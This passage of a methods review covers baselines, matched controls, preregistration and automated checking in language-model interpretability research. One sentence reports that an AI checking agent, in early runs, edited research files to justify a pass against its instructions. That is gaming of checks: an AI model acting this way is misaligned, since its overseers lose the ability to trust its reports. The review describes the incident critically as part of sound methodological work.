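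Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. Features that are active on a single word, such as "file", are the easiest to describe, and random networks produce many of them. One commenter found that all three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The thread also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The control produced many single-word features, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

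Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and found that features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained models but stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth of the random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models. A study that locates a concept at a certain layer because the features there are easy to describe has the same problem, and would do better to use a measure that separates trained networks from random ones.

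In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. The table compares ordinary autoencoders with these partly random ones on four measures, each with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
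| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look. The figures seem to come from the mildest restriction, which let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a learned component of up to 0.6. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large, and the restricted version is only partly a null.

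Korznikov and colleagues ran another experiment that is harder to explain away. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and checked whether the autoencoders could find them. All four designs explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Testing a method on data with known features shows whether it can find them, which no null model can show.

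### Beating a random network is often too easy

Suppose a probe predicts whether a trace will end correctly. In a trained model, its accuracy is 78% to 81% at every layer from 15 to 30, with the peak at layer 22. In copies of the model with random weights, it is 60% at every layer. All 16 layers then pass the random-weight test with the smallest possible p-value. The test shows that training matters, but it doesn't distinguish layer 22 from the other 15 layers.

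To support a claim about that layer, we have to compare it with the other candidate layers. Suppose layer 22 is right on 810 of 1,000 new traces and layer 21 on 800, and they disagree on 100. Layer 22 is then right on 55 of those 100 and layer 21 on 45. If the layers were equally accurate, the difference would have a standard error of 10 traces, as large as the difference itself, so the data don't show which layer is better.

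In Jacopin's rhyme study, the peak at the last token in Gemma passed the random-weight test, but random features in the trained model peaked at the same token.

Random networks are also poor stand-ins for reasoning models because they can't solve problems or write sensible traces. A researcher can feed them traces from the trained model, but they still can't serve as a comparison for claims that depend on the model's own choices, such as a change of plan. A partly trained checkpoint or a model from the same family without reasoning training is a more demanding comparison.

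Researchers should tune the comparison locations as carefully as the location they favour. Tuning the steering strength at layer 22 and reusing it everywhere else gives layer 22 an advantage. The strength at the other locations should be tuned for those locations, on separate data. The comparison should also include locations that another theory would predict, such as the last word of the previous line in the rhyme studies.

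### Heads that matter but do not carry the operation

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how far a claim about one component can get before a matched control stops it. He looked for attention heads that tell a model which operation to perform, such as addition or subtraction, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The candidates faced four tests:

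1. **Necessity.** Does disabling the head damage this kind of task more than others?
2. **Decoding.** Can a probe identify the task from the head's output?
3. **Reversal.** After disabling the head, does restoring its original output in the same prompt repair the damage?
4. **Transfer.** Does moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original one?

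The necessity test already guards against heads that the model needs for everything, because it includes a comparison with other tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on sums with clock times and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from disabling it, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%. Many papers would stop here and report that the head signals to the model which operation to use.

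The transfer test did not support that. When Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. But the rise was even larger, at 1.338, in the matched control, where the output came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The head's output had carried over something about the prompt in general. This head is in the first layer, where its only input is the token embeddings, so the task information that a probe finds there may be little more than which words the prompt contains.

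Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests with their effect in the prompt, but none transferred. In some cases, almost nothing changed. In others, the controls moved the answer about as much as the heads did, or the answer moved the wrong way.

A failed transfer can also mean that the test is too weak, so Quirke tried it on cases where it ought to work. A direction known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the operation open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, the same direction left the rate at 0%. The head experiments also used prompts with an explicit operation, so the test might have missed a head that does carry one. In a small network that Quirke trained himself, a direction did override an explicit instruction, raising the rate from 4% to 94%. This worked in only one of three training runs, because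 a suitable state had not formed in the other two. The best control of the same size reached 33%, so a comparison with no intervention would have overstated the effect.

The study covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and no confidence intervals for the head transfers, so Quirke doesn't conclude that the models lack a component that selects the operation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without being where the model stores its choice of operation, and that is enough for claims about location.

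### Shuffled difficulty and a range over layers

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* does not claim that any layer is special. Besides dimensionality, it measured how directly a model's activations move during a trace, defined as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. On 500 programming problems, the reasoning models took less direct paths when the problems were harder (median correlation −0.73). After correcting for trace length, the relationship reversed, with more direct paths on harder problems (+0.41). The correlation stayed close to zero (−0.04) for ordinary models from the same families, which are a much better comparison than random weights.

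The researchers then shuffled the difficulty ratings among the problems. They report that the reasoning models' correlations on programming lay in the tails of the shuffled results but give no figures. With 500 problems, 95% of shuffled correlations should fall between about −0.09 and +0.09. The +0.41 is well outside that range, but so is the uncorrected −0.73, which has the opposite sign. Shuffling therefore shows that difficulty and directness are related, but not which of the two correlations to believe. That depends on the length correction, and two other corrections ranked the results quite differently, although the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remained.

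The study measured five evenly spaced layers, chosen in advance, and reports the median and range. The table shows the corrected correlations for a typical model in each group.

| Problems and models | Median | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, reasoning | +0.41 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Programming, ordinary | −0.05 | −0.14 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics, reasoning | +0.05 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
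| Logic puzzles, reasoning | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.49 |

On programming, the effect appears at every depth, so no layer stands out from the others. On logic puzzles, a researcher who measured only one layer could have reported a clear effect in either direction, depending on the layer.

### The minimum null for each kind of claim

For each claim, the table lists the least demanding comparison that could still provide evidence against it. Shuffling the labels should preserve the blocks of related tokens and traces, and any search should be repeated for each draw from the null distribution.

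| Claim | Minimum null | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| The activations at this layer contain the property | Shuffled labels | The information is present |
| The model learned to represent it | Random or shuffled weights, with the trained embeddings kept | Training added something to the input |
| The probe detects more than the word or its position | A control task, or labels shuffled within each word or position | The shortcut doesn't explain the score |
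| This layer represents it best | Other layers of the same model, on new data | The layer beats its rivals |
| These tokens matter most | Tokens from the same traces, matched for frequency, position and type | The tokens differ from similar ones |
| This direction controls the behaviour | Random directions of the same size at the same place | The direction matters, wherever it acts |
| The model decides at this position | The same change at other positions, and random directions at each | The position matters for this behaviour in particular |
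| This head carries the operation | Transfers from prompts with the same operation or the same answer | The operation moves with the head's output |
| The behaviour depends on this circuit | Random circuits of the same size | The chosen edges matter |
| Harder problems change the internal path | Shuffled difficulty, after a correction for length | Difficulty matters beyond trace length |
| A change of plan helped | Continuations from the same point without the change | The change improved the outcome |

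## Which forms of preregistration suit work on the inside of models?

A comparison guards against forking paths only if the researcher chose it before seeing which comparisons would support the claim. Preregistration can prove this with a dated public record. Medicine and psychology have used it for years, and in 2026 several researchers tried it in studies of the inside of language models.

Preregistration works best as the second stage of a project. The researcher explores freely, picks one claim, writes a short registration for it and tests it once on prompts that nobody has run before. Registering a whole project from the start suits this field less well, because the first target or measure often turns out to be flawed.

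### What a researcher can fix in advance

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes the ideal that a registration should describe every step, allow only one reading of each, and rule out any further steps. Practice falls well short of this. Observers of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands found that the researchers made some decisions without realising they had a choice, so they could not have registered those decisions.

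Language model researchers can come closer to settling every analysis decision in advance because their whole analysis is a program. They can run it from start to finish on practice data, resolve most of the decisions they hadn't foreseen, and then preregister the finished code.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision and prompt template |
| Prompts | Source or generator, number, and rules for excluding any |
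| Position | Which token, and what to do if the tokenizer splits it |
| Layers | One layer, or a list and a rule for choosing from it |
| Thresholds | One value for the verdict, and others to report beside it |
| Event rule | The judge, its instructions, and how to treat unclear cases |
| Null | The comparison, and which units to shuffle or resample |
| Stopping rule | How many samples to take, and how few are too few |
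| Failure | Which results count against the claim, and which settle nothing |

Researchers have to explore to find the values for many of these items, especially the layer, the measure and the event rule. Researchers who don't yet know the best layer can still register the rule for choosing it, as long as they use separate data to make the choice.

### A sealed test of the option not taken

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a model's activations contain the path that the model is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B-it was given a description of a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, and answered with one letter. A probe used the activations at the last token before the answer to pick, from six candidates, the second state on the path that the model did not choose. The result counted as correct only if the probe was right in both of two related versions of the graph, which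 would happen by chance 1 time in 36 (2.8%).

Two early checks changed the study. The first target was the final state on the rejected path, but in all 300 pilot graphs the smallest reward printed in the prompt identified that state. The first model scored only 56% on the easiest graphs, below the registered minimum of 70%, so Sion stopped and looked for a more capable one.

Sion developed the probe on 4,800 graphs and sealed another 4,800 for a single test. An authorisation rule and an access log protected the sealed graphs, but would not have stopped an administrator from looking at them. On the development data, the best of the main probes scored 3.0%, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer scored 15.6%. The registration did not allow a new probe at this stage, so the test went ahead with one that was likely to fail. It scored 2.0% on 293 pairs, against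 19.5% for the text baseline, and failed because it beat only one of the four baselines it had to beat.

Further work on the development data explained the failure. The probe had compared the activations with fixed embeddings of the labels, a method that couldn't identify even labels printed in the prompt. When Sion used activations from the places where the model reads each label, accuracy rose to about 69%. Without a registration, that figure could easily have been presented as the main result and the earlier probe left out. Instead, the paper reports a failed test followed by an exploratory result.

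A control then showed that the 69% was weak evidence anyway. Only two states existed at that depth, one on each path, so a program could score 82% by identifying the chosen state and picking the other. The registration did not reveal this shortcut, and a registered test of the better probe would probably have passed. Sion had already written a plan for that test and cancelled it.

The third design used pairs of graphs in which the chosen path and the candidates stayed the same and only the continuation of the rejected path changed. The draft plan assumed that guessing would be right in both graphs 25% of the time. But a probe with no information that always gives opposite answers in the two graphs is right in both half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the draft rule every time. Sion replaced the rule before collecting the data.

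This plan also required the probe to identify the first state on the *chosen* path at least 80% of the time; otherwise, the result for the rejected path would count as inconclusive. The first attempt reached 40%, and a larger attempt reached 89%. That probe then identified the continuation of the rejected path 52.1% of the time, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18). It reached 70.3% when the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt. Sion treats both figures as exploratory and did not build another sealed test, because even a test with 600 new families of graphs would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage.

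### A registered grid and a post hoc headline

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Mamba carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens directly, and a gate controls how strongly each token overwrites that summary. The gate opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a line break. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share one gate. Jiang and Zhang asked whether the heads that respond most selectively to the start of a text are the ones the model relies on there.

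One team registered their main predictions and a grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, set of units, layer range, task and random seed. They ran half the grid because the registration postponed two of the four tasks. They added a comparison with transformers and a retrieval test as dated amendments before running either, and they label the analyses from the revision stage post hoc.

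The registration kept a failed prediction in the paper. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that at least three of four other measures would select largely the same units as theirs, with a Jaccard index above 0.4. The index was between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Without the registration, they could have dropped this comparison and no one would have noticed. They conclude that which units belong to the phenomenon depends on how researchers measure it.

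They also predicted that the gate's values would form two clusters in at least half of the cases, counting a case only if three of four statistical tests agreed. The prediction succeeded, with a rate of at least 87% in every model. If all four tests had to agree, the rate would have been 41.8% in the largest Mamba-2 model, and the prediction would have failed. Readers might suspect that they chose the more lenient rule to get a success, but the registration shows that they chose it beforehand. It doesn't show that this rule is the better one.

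A registered threshold can be as unrepresentative as one chosen later. At the registered value, heads that respond to two kinds of boundary had 4.8 to 6.4 times the effect of heads that respond only to the start of a text, but at other thresholds the ratio fell as low as 1.02. Jiang and Zhang report the whole range and don't base their argument on the ratio. If papers registered a few alternative values along with the main one, readers would routinely see how much a result varies with the threshold.

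Their newline effect failed for a different reason. On a set of encyclopedia articles, intervening on the units that respond to line breaks changed the prediction loss by +0.58 nats in one model and −0.58 in another, which looked like a reversal that emerged with scale. On a mixed collection of code, web pages and books, the change was never more than 0.04 nats. They reclassified the effect as a peculiarity of the first dataset. A preregistered test on that dataset alone would have confirmed the effect.

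The claim in the paper's title comes from a control added during revision. In the largest model, a second set of heads shared only 13 of 254 members with the first. Disabling the first set raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than disabling random heads did, and disabling the second raised it by 2.40. This is good but exploratory evidence that the first set is not the only one that matters. Readers who see "pre-registered" in a paper's description need to check which claims the registration covers.

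### Pass marks set before the analysis

For *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) preregistered four numerical pass marks. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, wrote an explanation of how it works, and tested the explanation on that model and four retrained copies.

| Test | Pass mark | Original model | Retrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs (Kullback-Leibler divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
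| Largest difference in weights (mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured patching effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured losses after removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original model narrowly fails one test and passes three, but McCann calls the three passes trivial and explains why. The weights match by construction, because the explanation is the trained model itself with labels on its parts. The two correlations are high because McCann changed the method of prediction. The planned method produced correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. The new method's predictions must mathematically equal the measured effect, apart from rounding.

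A pass mark therefore means little unless the registration also specifies how to calculate the score. The paper mentions one deviation from the original plan, a change in how training penalises large weights. But its text describes two more, the new method of prediction and the use of the trained model instead of a hand-written specification.

The marks still affected the conclusions. McCann reports the first result, 1.74 times the limit, as a near miss and did not relax the limit to fit it. The clear failures on the retrained copies led to the paper's main idea, that separately trained models do the same computation in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. McCann then found the same pattern in nine Pythia models. But none of the four marks concerns rotation, so this idea still needs its own registered test.

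### Leaving room for discovery

Some researchers object that preregistration would stifle discovery because discovery is exploratory. The work on rhymes supports this objection. The researchers who studied Claude expected it to improvise its rhymes, and a plan based on that expectation might not have included a search for rhyming words at the newline. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also think a new field benefits from a free-form start, but they believe this one now has enough experience to begin setting standards.

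The objection is a good reason not to register exploration, but it hardly applies to registering a later test, because the researcher can explore one set of prompts freely and keep another for confirmation. The main rule is to use each confirmation set only once. After the failed test, Sion treated the sealed graphs as used up and returned to the development data.

### Running the model first and registering later

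Anyone can download an open model's weights, run an experiment privately and then register the outcome as a prediction, and no registry could detect this. This can't happen with a clinical trial registered before it starts, because the patients' results do not exist yet.

A private search before registration matters less if the registered test uses new prompts. Suppose a researcher privately tests 20 false claims on the same prompts at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, at least one claim will pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If she registers a claim that passed and retests it on those prompts with the same settings, it is certain to pass again. On new prompts it has only a 5% chance, so her private search counts as ordinary exploration.

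A researcher must not be able to try many sets of fresh prompts and keep the one that best supports her claim. One solution is for another team to write the prompts and seal them until she has registered. Another is to register a program that generates prompts and take its random seed from a public source, such as a lottery draw, on a date after the registration. The confirmation prompts can't be generated until the seed is drawn, so nobody can run them early.

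Some claims concern a fixed set of problems, such as the 30 AIME problems from one year, so they can't be tested on new prompts. The researcher can instead register a prediction about an unreleased model, which only the developer's staff could examine beforehand. The registration would have to give layers as fractions of depth and specify how to handle a new tokenizer. A claim about location can be true of one model and false of the next, so a failed prediction wouldn't by itself refute the claim about the original model. For example, only one of 14 open models relied on the newline for rhymes.

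### Incentives and the case for simply rerunning

Maziarz argues that even a perfect registration does not change researchers' incentives. Journals reward novel results, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis, so researchers can register whichever design seems likely to produce something new. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". Even without pre-hacking, if 20 teams register the same test of an effect that does not exist, on average one will report finding it at the 5% significance level.

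A researcher who knows that steering a model has its strongest effect at the last token can register a claim about that token and expect it to pass. Naming rival token positions in the registration makes this harder, because the favoured position then has to beat them under equal conditions. Journals can also review the plan and accept the paper before the results exist. This format, called Registered Reports, removes the reward for a positive result, but teams still have a reason to choose an unusual design.

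Evidence is mixed on whether registration works in other fields. According to Maziarz, about half of registered psychology experiments left some planned hypotheses unreported. But a study of field experiments in economics found that plans could meaningfully reduce p-hacking if they were detailed enough. Vague registrations seem to do little to prevent it.

Another objection is that replication is cheaper. Sion recorded the activations for the sealed test in about 17 minutes for $0.75, and Jiang and Zhang needed about 170 GPU hours, nearly all on one consumer card. When experiments need so few resources, a rerun by another team on new prompts will often be more useful than careful registration by the first team, because it can reveal a lucky result, a coding error or dependence on one dataset.

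People who rerun a study have forking paths too. If they decide what counts as a successful replication after seeing the results, they can find success or failure as they please. A short registration for the rerun deals with this problem. They can also reproduce a flaw in the design, such as the shortcut in Sion's second design, which would have worked just as well on any number of new graphs. Catching that kind of flaw requires a check on what the measurement means.

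### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose such a check. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the measured effect supports the claim. Their proposal has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
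4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

One assumption in work on the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary is that patching doesn't activate pathways the model normally leaves unused. Sion's second design questionably assumed that a probe could find the rejected state only if the activations represented it separately from the chosen one. Writing that assumption down might have exposed the shortcut sooner.

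Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They report the same absence in 30 papers, but their coders read only the abstracts, so they could have missed such a section in the main text. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

Lin and Liu acknowledge that the proposal could produce boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering by saying that the rule covers only papers that use causal language. A disclosure does little to limit forking paths, because authors can write it after seeing the results. But it can catch errors that a registration would preserve, and including the assumptions in the registration takes only a few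 more lines.

### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after a paper is published. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

One proposal is a shared platform for replications, negative results and criticisms, which are now scattered across forums and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a result like the newline effect in Mamba failed to replicate on a second dataset, readers could see which later claims relied on it.

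This suits a field where standards change quickly, and Lan and colleagues sensibly describe the guidelines as minimum requirements, not proof of quality. But the platform is useful only if many researchers contribute. It also relies on criticism after publication, when critics can find a flaw in the published analysis but can't recover the analyses that its authors ran and left out, unless the authors kept a record.

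### Automated checking

In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one piece of interpretability research. The paper introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads the plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist.

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 research outputs, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the human experts found, and it reported 51 others. In one case, the original agent had calculated a score of 0.66 without disclosing that it used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. In another, the report said that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had recovered −4.2% of the model's performance.

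There is reason for some caution about the 51 extra failures. An item counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs, which tends to raise the number of failures. Some of the disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. Only one expert judged each output, and all three experts had co-written the paper, though they rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so a checker should work on files it cannot change.

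The comparison between plan and code is especially relevant to preregistration, and it failed in 23% of cases. For the research by people, though, Bai and colleagues had to extract the plan from the finished paper, which can't show that the researchers changed their plan after seeing the results. A dated registration would give the system an independent plan to compare with the code.

Agents can also do the research themselves, but it is hard to tell how well. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the components of six published circuits. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that could not design its own experiments. The language model behind both systems showed signs of having memorised at least one of the papers and could guess other answers from superficial cues.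 Agreement with a paper is also an imperfect standard, since one attention head that researchers had described as attending to the previous token gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

An agent that reproduces a famous finding provides little evidence for it. A better test is to give the agent a registered claim whose result nobody has published, along with new prompts and the registered code.

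### A registration that fits on a page

Suppose exploration suggests that "the model works hardest at the token after an equals sign". This claim is too vague to preregister because it doesn't define work or specify which other positions to compare. The location is also ambiguous, because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. The work of choosing "37" in "42 − 5 = 37" finishes at the equals sign, or at the space if the tokenizer treats that as a token.

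The registration below is for an imaginary open model with 40 layers. It measures settling depth, which is only a stand-in for effort, using the tuned lens rather than the logit lens to reduce error.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a new number follows an equals sign, the prediction of its first digit settles later than predictions at three kinds of rival position. |
| Model | One named version, with fixed precision, prompt template and temperature, and up to 4,000 tokens per trace. |
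| Exploration | 200 arithmetic word problems from a published generator. All results from these are exploratory. |
| Confirmation | 400 new problems from the same generator, one trace each. The seed is a public lottery draw one week after registration. |
| Target | The position that predicts the first digit. The number must not have appeared earlier in the problem or the trace. |
| Rival 1 | New numbers that don't follow an equals sign, as in "That leaves 37". |
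| Rival 2 | The first digit after a plus, minus or multiplication sign. |
| Rival 3 | The first word of a sentence, such as "Wait". |
| Matching | Compare targets only with rivals from the same tenth of the same trace. |
| Measure | The first layer from which the Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) between the tuned lens prediction and the final one stays at or below 0.5. |
| Instrument check | On the exploration problems, digits after an equals sign must settle at least one layer later when the model computes them than when it copies them. If not, stop and report that the measure is unsuitable. |
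| Statistic | The average difference per problem, then the average over problems, with a 95% interval from resampling whole problems 10,000 times. |
| Pass | For all three rivals, the whole interval is above one layer. |
| Failure | For at least one rival, the whole interval is below one layer. |
| Inconclusive | Any other result, or fewer than 300 usable problems for any rival. |
| Stopping rule | Run the 400 problems once and add no more. |
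| Also report | Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, and the ordinary logit lens. These don't change the verdict. |
| Assumption | The tuned lens reads targets and rivals equally well. A larger reading error at the targets on exploration data would count against this. |
| Amendments | Dated, and made before anyone generates the confirmation traces. Later changes are exploratory. |
| Rerun | A second team runs the same code with a new seed, then on the developer's next model with layers rescaled by depth. |

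The first rival explanation matters most. If the model settles on "37" just as late in "That leaves 37", the equals sign isn't the cause, and the model may settle late on new results wherever they appear.

The claim passes only if it beats every rival, so the three comparisons need no correction for multiple tests. A false claim is no better than at least one rival and can pass only by beating that rival by chance, which the other comparisons don't make more likely.

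The exploration data should show whether 400 problems are enough. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4 layers across problems, its standard error is 4/√400 = 0.2 layers. The observed difference would have to be at least about 1.4 layers for the whole 95% interval to lie above one layer.

A pass would support the claim that, in this model and on these problems, predictions of new numbers after an equals sign settle later than predictions at the three rival positions. To claim that the model works hardest there, the researcher would need a second registered measure that doesn't depend on a lens, such as how much the prediction worsens when she disables some of the layers only at that position.
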